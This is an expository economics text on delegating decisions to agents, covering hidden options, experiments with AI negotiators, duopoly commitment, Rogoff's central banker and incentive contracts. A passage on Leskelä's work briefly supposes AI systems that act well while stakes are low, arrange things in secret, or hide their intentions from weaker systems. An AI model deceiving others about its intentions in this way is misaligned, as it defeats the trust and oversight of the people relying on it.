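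An agent can also use its knowledge to win more discretion than the principal would otherwise give. Auster and Pavoni study an agent who knows of options the principal doesn't know about. She can permit only the options she is aware of, and the agent decides which ones to mention before she sets the limits. In the investment example, suppose the manager doesn't mention any project costing between 0.7 and 0.89. With full knowledge, the owner would have set the cap at 0.8 and lost 0.0293 on average. Now she has to choose between stopping at 0.7, with an average loss of 0.0317, and also allowing 0.89, with an average loss of 0.0313, so she allows the larger project. The manager's average loss, measured from what he wants, falls by half.

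The general prediction is that such agents reveal extreme options and hide moderate ones. Auster and Pavoni report support for this from a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Investors who knew less about finance said their advisers had offered them fewer products, and they saw those products as more extreme. However, the answers are self-reported, and advisers might have offered fewer products simply to avoid confusing clients.

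### Calculation and bargaining skill

So far competence has meant information. An agent may instead be better at calculating, and draw conclusions from shared facts that the principal could not reach in time. For a principal with no opponent, the two kinds of competence have much the same effect, because in both cases the agent knows better which action is right. Bargaining skill, by contrast, is the ability to get another party to agree to good terms, so its value depends on who that party is. The broker in the house sale needed this skill as well as his knowledge of the buyer's value.

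Recent experiments with AI negotiators help measure this skill, because a researcher can change the agent while keeping the principal and the goods the same. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees. A model interviewed each employee about what to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without consulting anyone. In two runs of the market, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In two others, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is roughly a fifth of the median price of $12.

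Anthropic adds that the stronger agents may have picked better opportunities, which would exaggerate the effect. The participants were also volunteers from one firm trading with colleagues. The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A principal who judges an agent by her own satisfaction may therefore keep a bad one.

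Telling the agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. But an experiment by Imas and colleagues, summarized in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), suggests that instructions do matter, because results varied more when people wrote prompts for their agents than when people bargained with each other directly.

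Skill may also matter more for the seller than for the buyer. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over cars, electronics and houses with real retail prices. Stronger models got better deals in both roles. But against the weakest model, GPT-3.5, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's moved it by only 2.6. Buyers with large budgets also settled for smaller discounts, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. All nine models are now old, so these patterns matter more than how the models ranked.

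A stronger negotiator might enlarge the total gain or take more of it, a distinction Liang and Xu (2026) draw in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. They ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller who didn't. The strongest models secured 98.9 percent of the possible joint gain, before any deduction for delay, and the weakest secured 91.0 percent. The weakest accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, which the strongest never did.

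A model's general ability was a poorer guide to who got the gain. When a weaker OpenAI model replaced a stronger one as buyer, the buyer's share fell only from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Alibaba's strongest model bargained poorly as a seller, keeping just 27 percent of the gain against other companies' strongest models, while Google's kept 48 percent.

Differences in the two sides' patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that came from the experiment's settings. The prompts set how patient each side was, and both agents knew both figures, so a principal could improve her share by changing the patience stated in her agent's prompt, without finding a more skilful agent. That gain depended on the other side believing the stated figure, which the experiment gave it no reason to doubt.

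## Choosing when the principal can commit and the agent cannot

In a market with two firms, the value of a commitment and the value of an agent's knowledge can both be measured in profit. Suppose both firms sell the same product, and each earns a − Q per unit after production costs, where Q is the two firms' total output and a measures the strength of demand. The principal owns one firm and the opponent owns the other. The opponent knows a, but the principal knows only its mean m and its variance v, which is the average squared distance of a from m. Her agent, a sales manager, knows a and shares her interest in the firm's profit, but the opponent would not believe any promise the manager made.

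Suppose the principal commits to a quantity x. The opponent sees x and maximizes y(a − x − y) by choosing y = (a − x)/2. Each unit then earns (a − x)/2, so the principal's average profit is x(m − x)/2. This is largest at x = m/2, where she earns m²/8 on average.

Now suppose she lets the manager choose the quantity, at the same time as the opponent chooses. Each side's best reply is half of what the other leaves, so x = (a − y)/2 and y = (a − x)/2. Each makes a/3 units and earns a/3 per unit, for a profit of a²/9. The average of a² is m² + v, so the manager earns (m² + v)/9 on average. When v is greater than m²/8, this is more than the m²/8 she earns on average by committing.

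When m = 12, the threshold variance is 18. If a is equally likely to be 8 or 16, the variance is 16. A principal who commits to 6 earns 6 when demand is weak and 30 when it is strong, which averages 18. The manager earns 7.1 or 28.4, which averages 17.8, so the principal should commit. If a is equally likely to be 6 or 18, the variance is 36. Committing to 6 still earns 18 on average, but the manager earns 4 or 36, which averages 20, so the principal should delegate.

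The manager gains from variance even though nobody in the model likes risk. Dewit and Leahy (2006), in *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly*, explain this by the shape of the profit function. When demand is strong, the manager sells more units and earns more on each, so profit rises with the square of a. If the quantity is fixed, only the earnings per unit rise.

Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, studied the same choice for a single firm that can either fix its output early or wait for news about demand. Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, reports that they found that with linear demand and costs, the firm should give up its lead once demand is volatile enough. Ruble's own example makes costs uncertain instead and fits the formulas above exactly. The average margin is 0.5 and its variance is a², where a is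 now the size of the cost shock, so committing earns 1/32 and waiting earns (1 + 4a²)/36.

The formula m²/8 holds only if demand is always strong enough for the opponent to produce something. Lafay, in *A Competitive Duopoly where Information Spillovers can be Mutually Advantageous*, notes that otherwise the leader's profit also depends on the variance of demand. If a is 4 or 20, a principal who commits to 6 loses 2 on every unit in the weak market, even if the opponent produces nothing. With her best fixed quantity, about 4.7, she earns 16.3, while the manager earns 23.1. *How Risk Disciplines Pre-commitment* likewise finds that the leader's quantity changes with risk even though the firms are risk-neutral.

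### How much the agent has to know

A manager who can only forecast demand earns less than one who knows it. Suppose a is equally likely to be 6 or 18, the manager's forecast is right 80 percent of the time, and the opponent knows the forecast. The manager expects a to be 15.6 after a forecast of strong demand and 8.4 after a forecast of weak demand. Replacing a with these figures in a²/9 gives an average profit of 17.4, which is less than the 18 from committing. A manager who is right 90 percent of the time earns 18.6. Delegating and committing are equally profitable when the manager is right about 85 percent of the time.

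The principal could work this out without knowing a, but she needs to know how variable demand is and how often the manager has been right about it. She should then subtract what the manager costs her, since even perfect knowledge is worth only 2 more than the commitment in this market.

### Rules and minimum quantities

A commitment can be a rule instead of a single number. If the principal could bind the manager to make half of a, whatever a turns out to be, the firm would earn a²/8 each time and (m² + v)/8 on average. That average is 20 when a is 8 or 16, and 22.5 when a is 6 or 18. The rule earns more than either fixing the quantity or leaving the manager free, because it keeps the advantage of leading and also uses what the manager knows. The principal therefore faces the dilemma only when it cannot make such a rule credible.

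The manager would want to break the rule, though. When a is 8, the rule requires 4 units, the opponent replies with 2, and the firm earns 8. But once the opponent has settled on 2, the manager could earn 9 by making only 3. An opponent who expects this makes more than 2, and if nothing binds the manager, both end up making a/3. A contract might not help. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, assume that contracts cannot depend directly on the state of the world, because an outsider may be unable to verify it even afterwards. A court can count the units a firm made, but it may be unable to tell what demand was.

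A minimum quantity avoids this problem because it depends only on the number of units made. Suppose a is 8 or 16 and the principal commits to making at least 4, leaving the manager free to make more. In the weak market, the minimum binds, the opponent makes 2, and the firm earns 8 rather than 7.1. In the strong market, the manager makes 5.3 anyway, and the firm earns 28.4 as before. If a is 6 or 18, the best minimum is 3.

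| Possible values of a | Fixed quantity | Manager with full discretion | Manager with a minimum | Binding rule of half of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 16 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 20.0 |
| 6 or 18 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 22.5 |

The minimum does better than full discretion in both markets. In the calmer one it also beats the fixed quantity, which changes the decision from committing fully to delegating with a minimum. Ruble credits the general result to Maggi's *Endogenous Leadership in a New Market* (1996). If a firm can add capacity later, buying some early is profitable as long as the worst possible news would not close the market. Spencer and Brander's firm sometimes did best to commit to nothing because it had to choose between investing early and investing late. The gain from a minimum is small in these examples, though, and shrinks towards zero as the weakest possible market gets weaker.

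### An opponent who can also commit

So far, the opponent has waited for the principal's firm to move. If the opponent can also commit, leaving the decision to the manager lets the opponent move first. The opponent then commits to a/2, the manager's best reply is a/4, and the firm earns a²/16. The firm's profit averages 10 when a is 8 or 16 and 11.3 when a is 6 or 18. In both markets, the principal would do better to commit to 6 before the opponent moves.

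Dewit and Leahy call this kind of commitment defensive. Their example is the chemical company Kerr-McGee, which announced its own investment plans before its rival Du Pont had finished expanding, forcing Du Pont to revise its plans. Lafay shows that when both firms know demand and each can produce early to get ahead of the other, both produce too soon, neither gains a lead, and together they lose about 10.5 percent of the industry's profit. With enough uncertainty about demand, neither firm wants to go first. Maggi's model instead predicts that one firm will commit early while an identical rival waits to see how the market develops.

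### The four cases

If the opponent cannot lead, the principal's choice depends on whether she can commit and whether the manager can. If she neither commits nor knows a, she produces m/3 and earns m²/9, which is 16. A manager who could commit after learning a would choose a/2 without being given a rule. The table gives average profits, first when a is 8 or 16 and then when it is 6 or 18.

| Who can commit | Principal decides | Manager decides |
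|---|---|---|
| Both | 18 / 18 | 20 / 22.5 |
| Principal only | 18 / 18 | 17.8 / 20 |
| Manager only | 16 / 16 | 20 / 22.5 |
| Neither | 16 / 16 | 17.8 / 20 |

The principal should keep the decision only if demand varies little and she alone can commit. In the other cases she should delegate, as in the house sale. When neither side can commit, she gains v/9 by delegating, however small v is.

These comparisons assume that the manager wants exactly what the principal wants. But an agent who can commit when the principal cannot is often credible because he wants something different and would carry out the announced policy for his own sake.

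### Rogoff's central banker

The best-known example comes from monetary policy. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that a government can fail to stick to the best policy even when it has good intentions and nothing unexpected happens. Suppose it promises zero inflation and unions and employers set wages accordingly. A little surprise inflation would then lower real wages and raise employment, so the government is tempted to cause some. But wage-setters foresee this and set higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

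Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. A simplified model shows the benefits and drawbacks. Employment rises by one point for each point of inflation that wage-setters didn't expect, and it also moves with a random shock that has mean 0 and variance 2. The public wants zero inflation and employment one point above normal. Its loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between actual and desired employment.

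If wage-setters expect inflation of e and there is no shock, a government with the public's preferences sets inflation at (e + 1)/2. If they expect zero inflation, it sets inflation at one half. Their expectation is correct only when e is 1, so inflation averages 1 and employment is no higher than normal.

If the banker counts the inflation part of the loss w times as heavily as the public does, average inflation falls to 1/w. But the banker also offsets a smaller fraction of each shock, 1/(1 + w). The public's average loss is then 1 + 1/w² + 2(1 + w²)/(1 + w)².

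| Who sets inflation, and how | Average inflation | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Government with the public's preferences | 1 | 3.00 |
| Inflation fixed at zero | 0 | 3.00 |
| Banker with w = 2.4 | 0.42 | 2.34 |
| Binding rule that offsets half of each shock | 0 | 2.00 |

With these numbers, full discretion and a rigid rule are equally bad, and a banker with w = 2.4 does better than either. Rogoff proves in his own model that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A banker who cared only about inflation would act just as the rigid rule does and let employment swing with every shock.

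The binding rule in the last row is better still, and there may be other ways to get its result. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* argues for a banker with ordinary preferences and an unusually low inflation target. In the example, a banker who weighs inflation and employment as the public does but aims for inflation of −1 produces zero inflation on average and still offsets half of each shock, for a loss of 2. The result depends on employment not carrying over from one year to the next, and on the banker taking seriously a target that the public doesn't want. Herrendorf and Lockwood reply in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored* that when wage-setters learn something about the shock before they sign, Rogoff's banker remains the best choice, even if the government can also set targets. The temptation to inflate then varies,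 so a fixed target cannot always offset it. Mash (2000) adds in *The Time Inconsistency of Monetary Policy with Inflation Persistence* that if inflation tends to persist, a banker who is more patient than the public also reduces the problem.

How much this matters depends on how strong the temptation is. Orphanides (1999) drops the assumption that stable prices and full employment are incompatible aims, and lets inflation adjust slowly. If discretion has some benefit in that model, a rule is best only in certain circumstances.

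### Limits with an exception

Rogoff's banker does most harm when a shock is large. Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992 that the government should keep the power to overrule the banker, at a cost to itself. In the example, let the banker have w = 2.4 and let overruling cost the government 1. In a year without a shock, the banker sets inflation at 0.42 and the government would like 0.71. Overruling would reduce its loss by only 0.17, so it doesn't interfere. In a slump that takes three points off employment, the banker would choose inflation of 1.30 and the government would like 2.21. Overruling would now save it 1.65. The banker foresees this and sets inflation at 1.50, where overruling would save exactly 1, and so keeps control of policy. (These figures leave out a small effect, because wage-setters who know about the power will expect slightly more inflation.)

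This arrangement works because the government suffers a penalty for overruling the banker. If there were no penalty, the government would overrule the banker every year, and wage-setters would expect inflation of 1 again. If the penalty were too large, the banker could ignore the slump. New Zealand's government has a similar power to override its Reserve Bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England in extreme economic circumstances. But no government can set the penalty as precisely as Lohmann's model requires, because much of it is the political embarrassment of being seen to interfere.

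A limit can also leave the agent discretion without anyone overruling its decisions. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies people deciding how much to save. They expect to learn more about their needs later, which is a reason to keep their options open, but they also expect to be tempted to overspend, which is a reason to restrict those options. The agent is the same person at a later date, better informed but less trustworthy. Amador and colleagues derive the conditions under which the best arrangement is a minimum amount of saving with complete freedom above it. The manager's minimum quantity and the cap on investment in a new shop have the same form.

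That cap was 0.8, for a manager who knows the best amount but always wants to invest 0.2 more. Halac and Yared show in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* that a principal who can check the agent's information cheaply enough should add an escape clause. Here, the manager may invest anything up to the cap or ask for a check, after which he gets the best amount. He asks only when the best amount is above 0.8, since otherwise he can get closer to what he wants without asking. In those cases the owner's loss under the cap alone averages 0.013, so adding the clause is worthwhile if a check costs her less than that. When checks are more expensive, Halac and Yared find that she may do better to require them only for intermediate amounts.

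### When the principal may overrule the agent

If the owner of the new shop keeps the final say, the manager's decision is in effect advice. In *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) ask what an owner can do if she can't promise to follow the manager's advice but can rule out some decisions beforehand. In their example, a university hasn't promised to follow a department's advice about a lecturer, but it has ruled out every option between granting tenure and letting the lecturer go.

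In the investment example, the owner does best to rule out every amount except 0.29 and 0.71. The manager then recommends the smaller amount when the best amount is below 0.3, and the larger one otherwise. If he recommends 0.71, the owner infers that the best amount averages 0.65. She has ruled out investing 0.65, and 0.71 is much closer to it than 0.29 is, so she follows his recommendation without having promised to. Her average loss is 0.0392, compared with 0.061 if she takes advice with every option open and 0.040 if she gives the manager full discretion.

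Adding a third option would make her worse off here. Unless the options were far apart, she would be tempted to switch to a lower amount than he recommended, and spacing them out enough to remove the temptation would make them poor choices of amount. The advantage over full discretion is also tiny at this bias. The practical benefit is to an owner who can't give up the final say, since she can do about as well while keeping it. Krishna and Morgan find that she could pay the manager enough to align his interests fully with hers, which would also remove any reason to overrule him, but that this is never worth the cost.

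The power to overrule also affects what the opponent expects. A tough agent helps little if the opponent thinks the principal is softer and will step in. In Schelling's example, if the principal could take her move back from the bystander, the opponent would go right again and she would lose what she had gained by delegating.

If the principal is the tougher of the two, the same power helps her. A seller who has publicly committed to a minimum price can veto any deal below it, so a buyer gains nothing by talking her broker down below that price. But she must also be unable to approve a lower price, or the buyer will go around the broker and ask her for one.

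### Where the power to commit comes from

Principals and agents differ in their ability to commit partly for legal reasons. An owner can sign a contract that commits the firm's assets, or agree to forfeit money if she breaks her word. An employee usually has nothing comparable to offer, and a promise beyond his authority may not bind the firm. Kolotilin and colleagues point out that to give him formal authority, the owner might have to sell him the assets concerned, which is impractical if she needs them for other purposes.

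Reputation can make either the principal or the agent better able to commit. It favours the developer with a hundred houses over her broker, but a family selling its only house has no future buyers to impress, while its broker may deal with the same buyers' agents every month.

An opponent also often can't tell whether an agent hired for his judgement has kept a promise. If a manager promises to produce half of whatever demand turns out to be, and then produces less, an opponent who doesn't know demand can't distinguish a broken promise from a weak market. A promise to charge published prices is easier to check, because anyone can compare the price with the list. The more the agent's decision depends on private knowledge, the harder it is for others to hold him to a rule about it.

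The opponent also has to consider how long the agent will keep the job. An agent may sincerely intend to hold out for a price, but the principal can dismiss him once holding out becomes expensive. Central bankers are more credible when the government can't easily remove them before their terms end. But principals usually want to be able to dismiss an agent whose judgement they are still testing, and that power makes even a good agent's promises less credible.

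Few commitments are completely reliable. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that abandons its plans with a fixed probability known to the public. Suppose the principal in the market example likewise has a known probability r of abandoning her quantity and choosing again, still without knowing a, and the opponent must act before he knows whether she has. Her best announced quantity is then 4m/(8 + r), and she earns m²/(8 + r) on average. With r = 0 this is m²/8, and with r = 1 it is the m²/9 she would earn without any commitment. When a is 8 or 16, a one-in-ten chance of backing out reduces her average profit from 18 to 17.8, which is what the manager earns, so she should delegate if she is more likely than that to back out.

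### Whether AI agents will be more credible than people

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers how well future AI systems could commit to one another in a world where none of them dominates. Early writers on AI safety often expected such systems to be very good at it. Two programs could read each other's source code, or let a trusted third party read it, and each could make its behaviour depend on the other's code. An agent that was both competent and transparent in this way would be the easy case, and the principal could simply delegate to it.

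Leskelä doubts this will happen soon. Developers produce capable systems mainly by training them in large, complex environments, and the results may be as hard to interpret as human brains. AI systems could also differ from one another much more than people do. Humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living in groups, so they may be better at judging each other's honesty than separately trained systems would be. Leskelä concludes that early AI systems might be poor at committing although they are better than people at almost everything else. Later ones might redesign themselves to be easier to read, if that brought them better deals. But a system could arrange something in secret before it became transparent, and a more capable system might hide its intentions from a less capable one.

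Testing may be a way round the network's opacity that doesn't require anyone to understand it. The network's owner could give the other side a copy to test in thousands of invented negotiations. This would work only if the network behaved the same way in the real negotiation as in the tests, and if its owner then used that network and not another. The owner would have to commit to the second condition, because the tests cannot guarantee it.

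The other methods Leskelä considers also have drawbacks. A much more powerful system could judge whether others meant what they said, but running it might cost more than the deals were worth. A reputation for honesty is weak evidence if the stakes keep rising, because a system that plans far ahead would behave well while the stakes are low, whatever it intends to do later. A simple automatic device is easier to verify, but it can't represent a complicated agreement and may go off by mistake.

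Deploying a separate agent with different goals doesn't remove the problem either. If that agent is as complex as the system that sent it, the opponent has no more reason to believe it than the system itself. Leskelä suggests training an agent for one particular negotiation and letting the opponent see how its developers trained it. But carrying out whatever the agent agrees to would probably take a more general and less transparent system.

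Leskelä's argument is about hypothetical systems and contains no measurements. It also concerns commitments between AI systems, and leaves mostly open whether they could commit to people. For a principal choosing an agent today, ordinary sources of credibility may matter more than the agent's design. A company can publish a price list and accept legal liability for the deals its software makes, so a customer can rely on the company without knowing how the software decides.

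## Binding the agent by contract

The manager in the two-firm market knew the state of demand but could not make a promise that the rival firm would believe. His employer can address this problem with a contract that changes what he wants. If she pays him partly by the number of units he sells, he gains by producing more than the profit-maximizing amount, and a rival who has seen the contract will expect him to do so. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) call this strategic delegation, a term they credit to Schelling. They trace its formal theory to three closely related models, by Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), and Sklivas in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987).

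### How a sales bonus works

Suppose first that everyone knows the strength of demand, a, is 12, so each unit earns 12 minus the two firms' total output. If both firms maximize profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16.

Now the principal pays her manager in proportion to the sum of the firm's profit and a bonus of s per unit. He acts as if each unit earned s more than it does, so his best reply to the opponent's output of y rises from (12 − y)/2 to (12 + s − y)/2. The opponent has read the contract and still maximizes his own profit, so he makes (12 − x)/2 if he expects the manager to make x. Both are giving best replies when the manager makes (12 + 2s)/3 units and the opponent makes (12 − s)/3. Raising s by 1 therefore raises the manager's output by two thirds of a unit and lowers the opponent's by a third.

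The principal's profit is (12 − s)(12 + 2s)/9, which is largest at s = 3. Her manager then makes 6 units and the opponent makes 3, so she earns 18 and the opponent earns 9. She would have earned the same 18 by committing to 6 units herself. The bonus doesn't add to her wage bill, because she can lower the manager's fixed salary until his total pay matches what he could earn elsewhere.

In Fershtman and Judd's own version, the owner bases the manager's pay on a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Revenue doesn't account for production costs, so the manager acts as if they were lower. If a unit costs 6 to make, equal weights on profit and revenue have the same effect as a bonus of 3 per unit. If it costs 2, the owner can match that bonus only by giving profit a negative weight, which cuts the manager's pay when profit rises.

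The great advantage of a bonus over a fixed quantity is that the manager can still use what he knows. Suppose demand again varies, and everyone but the principal knows a. With the best bonus, m/4, she earns m²/8 + v/9 on average, where m and v are the mean and variance of a. She gets both the m²/8 she would earn by committing to a quantity herself and the v/9 that the manager's knowledge adds when he has full discretion.

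| Possible values of a | Fixed quantity | Manager with full discretion | Manager with a bonus of 3 | Binding rule of half of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 16 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| 6 or 18 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 22.5 |

The bonus does slightly worse than the binding rule because it is the same size in weak and strong markets, while the ideal bonus would grow with demand. But it is easier to enforce, because it depends only on profit and units sold, which the firm's accounts record.

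### When the opponent hires a manager too

The opponent can also pay his manager a bonus. If his bonus is t, the principal's best bonus is (12 − t)/4, and the same formula gives his best response to her bonus. Each bonus is the best response to the other when both are 2.4. Each manager then makes 4.8 units and each firm earns 11.52, less than the 16 each earned without bonuses. The table shows the principal's profit first and again covers the case where demand is known.

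| | Opponent pays no bonus | Opponent pays 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal pays no bonus | 16 / 16 | 10.24 / 17.92 |
| Principal pays 2.4 | 17.92 / 10.24 | 11.52 / 11.52 |

Each principal earns more by paying the bonus, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because when both pay the bonus, both earn less than if neither did. Customers benefit because the firms produce more and charge less.

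Fershtman and Judd point out that owners can avoid the dilemma when demand is certain. An owner could sign a contract that forces her manager to make exactly 4 units. The rival owner then gains nothing from an aggressive contract, because her manager would not cut output in response, so he does best to make 4 units too. Both this outcome and the dilemma are equilibria, and Fershtman and Judd expect owners to settle on the one that pays both of them more. Their prediction therefore depends on demand being uncertain. An owner who doesn't know demand wants a manager who can respond to it, but such a manager will also cut output when a rival is aggressive.

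The best contract is different if the firms compete by setting prices. Suppose each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own margin per unit and r is the other firm's. Without special contracts, both choose a margin of 4 and earn 32. If the principal charges her manager 0.54 for each unit he sells, he raises his margin to 4.29. This sends customers to the opponent, who raises his own margin to 4.07. The principal earns 32.1 and the opponent 33.2, so the opponent gains more from her contract than she does. If both owners use such contracts, they charge their managers 0.55 a unit and each firm earns 33.3. Sklivas also found that the incentives owners choose push firms towards perfect competition when managers set quantities and towards collusion when they set prices.

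Fershtman and Judd generally advise a principal to distort her agent's incentives in whichever direction makes the other side's agents behave better for her. If heavy advertising makes rivals advertise less, an owner should reward her manager for advertising, or hire someone who already likes to advertise. Rogoff's central banker is likewise chosen for existing preferences. The distortion shrinks when there are many competitors, since no single rival's reaction matters much. In the quantity example, ten identical firms would each pay a bonus of about 1.1, and a hundred would each pay about 0.12. The distortion also shrinks when the firms' costs vary independently, because a bonus fixed in advance is then more often the wrong size.

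Contracts can also remove the dilemma if both sides can see them. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai prove in *Observable Contracts* (1991) that when players act through agents with observable contracts, every Pareto optimal outcome of the game can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse, and subgame perfection rules out empty threats. In the quantity example, one Pareto optimal outcome is for each firm to make 3 units and earn 18.

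In a simple example, each owner publicly promises her manager a fee for making 3 units if the other firm makes 3, and 12 units if it makes any other amount. If one owner switched to a more aggressive contract, the other firm's manager would make 12 units, enough to wipe out the margin, so neither owner switches. Under these contracts the managers could instead both make 12 units, so a more careful design is needed to ensure that 3 units each is the only equilibrium. Owners may also have legal reasons to avoid such contracts. Fershtman and Judd left pay based on the rival's results out of their model, partly because the law might treat it as a device for collusion.

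### Contracts the opponent cannot see

All this assumes that the opponent knows what the contract says. Fershtman and Judd defend the assumption by noting that firms rarely change managers' contracts, so managers who compete for years should learn one another's incentives. An owner with a bonus scheme also wants her rival to know about it. But as Koçkesen and Ok observe, outsiders can't see the contracts in most real transactions, and an owner can show a rival one document while her manager works under another.

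Suppose the opponent believes that the manager has a bonus of 3, and so makes only 3 units. The principal can then secretly drop the bonus. Without it, the manager maximizes profit by making 4.5 units, and the firm earns 20.25 instead of the 18 it would earn with the bonus. The opponent can work this out, so he doesn't believe in the bonus. The only quantities consistent with this reasoning are 4 units each, the same as if neither firm had hired a manager.

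Katz (1991) generalized this in *Game-Playing Agents*. Secret contracts do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game if two conditions hold and everyone knows it. First, a contract must exist that solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard. Second, the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. The principal can then always make the agent do what she would do herself, and the opponent expects her to do so.

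Katz thought that these conditions would usually fail. A contract may then contain terms that the principal needs for reasons unrelated to the opponent but that also commit the agent. Suppose the manager works hard only if he gets a bonus of at least 3 for each unit he sells, and the firm would lose more than 2.25 if he slacked. The principal then has no reason to drop the bonus in secret, because the change in output would gain her only 2.25. An opponent who knows how managers in the industry behave can therefore expect the bonus without seeing the contract. An ordinary commission can thus work partly like a public commitment, but only up to the size that the principal would have chosen anyway.

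According to Fershtman and Kalai's *Unobserved Delegation*, a principal may gain from delegating even when the delegation is hidden and she could play the game herself. Whether she gains depends on whether she gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the situation may repeat, and how likely the opponent is to see the arrangement. A small chance that the opponent misperceives the arrangement raises a further difficulty, which Bagwell found for a leader's own moves.

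### Secret contracts when the opponent moves first

Katz's result concerns Nash equilibria, some of which rest on threats that a principal would not carry out herself. Koçkesen and Ok saw that a secret contract might make such a threat believable. In their example, a responder playing for herself would accept even a low offer, so the proposer makes one and she gets 1 rather than the 5 that a high offer would give her.

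Suppose she can hire an agent at a total cost of 1, and the proposer sees whether she has hired one but not the contract. She can choose a tough contract, which pays the agent only if he rejects a low offer or accepts a high one, or a weak contract, which pays him only if he accepts. A proposer who could see the tough contract would make the high offer, and she would keep 4 after paying for the agent.

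The proposer can't see the agent's contract, so he has to guess whether it is weak or tough. A low offer earns him 5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while a high offer earns him 1 either way. He therefore makes the high offer only if he is at least 80 percent sure that the contract is tough. In one group of equilibria, he would be less sure than that if he met an agent, so the responder doesn't hire one. In another, he is sure enough, so the responder hires an agent with the tough contract and he makes the high offer.

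Koçkesen and Ok argue that only the second group is plausible. A responder who wanted to accept low offers could do that herself without paying anyone, so the proposer should take the hiring of an agent as evidence that the contract is tough. They prove a similar result for a large class of sequential games. The principal will delegate, and gain by doing so, if some Nash equilibrium gives her more than she can get by playing for herself and the opponent's strategy in that equilibrium contains no empty threats. This holds as long as the agent is cheap enough and the players draw reasonable conclusions from unexpected moves.

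This outcome doesn't contradict Katz, because the high offer was already a Nash equilibrium outcome before anyone hired an agent. It also explains why secrecy matters less here than when firms compete on quantity. The manager's bonus made him overproduce every day, so the owner was always tempted to drop it. The responder's agent would do something costly only after a low offer, which is never made. Since she doesn't expect him to carry out the threat, she has no reason to replace the contract in secret. A tough agent can thus secure the best of the existing equilibria for her, but he can't get her an outcome outside that set, as an observable commitment sometimes can.

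Koçkesen later let both players hire agents in *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007). Secret contracts can then support any Nash equilibrium outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other could force on him. Some of these outcomes are better for both players than what they would reach without agents, so agents can also help them cooperate. But because so many outcomes are possible, a principal can learn little from the theory about which one to expect.

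### Rewriting the contract

A tough contract, which requires the responder's agent to reject low offers, may not survive renegotiation. If the proposer offers only 1, rejecting it leaves the responder with nothing, so she and her agent can both gain by cancelling the contract, accepting the offer and sharing the 1. A proposer who expects this makes the low offer, even if the original contract was public.

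Gerratana and Koçkesen found that a contract can survive if the principal doesn't see what the opponent did. In their smaller version of the same game, the low offer is worth 2 to the proposer and 1 to the responder's side, and the high offer is worth 1 to the proposer and 2 to the responder's side. The agent collects the payoff for the responder's side and pays the principal 2 if he accepts the offer and 0.5 if he rejects it.

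After a high offer, the agent accepts and breaks even. After a low offer, he would lose 1 by accepting and 0.5 by rejecting, so he rejects. He would now like to tell the principal that the offer was low and that she should take, say, 1 and let him accept. But he would like to say the same after a high offer and keep the difference. The principal expects high offers, so she refuses any new contract that pays her less than 2. The proposer knows she will refuse, so he makes the high offer.

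A seller is in much the same position when her broker phones to say that the buyer won't go above 45. The buyer may be stubborn, or the broker may want a quick sale. If she always refuses because she can't tell which is true, the buyer has more reason to believe that her minimum price is firm. Not knowing helps her bargain, but she will also lose some good sales.

This protection fails in a game that looks very similar, a sequential battle of the sexes. The opponent chooses Left or Right, and the agent then makes his own choice between the two. If they match on Left, the opponent gets 2 and the principal's side gets 1. If they match on Right, the opponent gets 1 and the principal's side gets 2. Otherwise both sides get nothing. The principal would like an agent who always answers Right, since the opponent would then choose Right too. To make the agent always answer Right, the contract has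 to charge him 2 for answering Right and at least 3 for answering Left.

But suppose the opponent chooses Left anyway. If the agent keeps to the contract, he collects nothing and loses the 2 he pays the principal. He can instead offer to pay her 2.5 whatever he does. She would get only 2 under the old contract whatever the opponent chose, so she accepts without needing to know the opponent's choice. The agent then answers Left and collects 1, so he loses only 1.5. The opponent foresees this and chooses Left. The threat fails here because the agent can offer a new contract that is sure to suit the principal, which he couldn't do in the bargaining game, where the threat survived.

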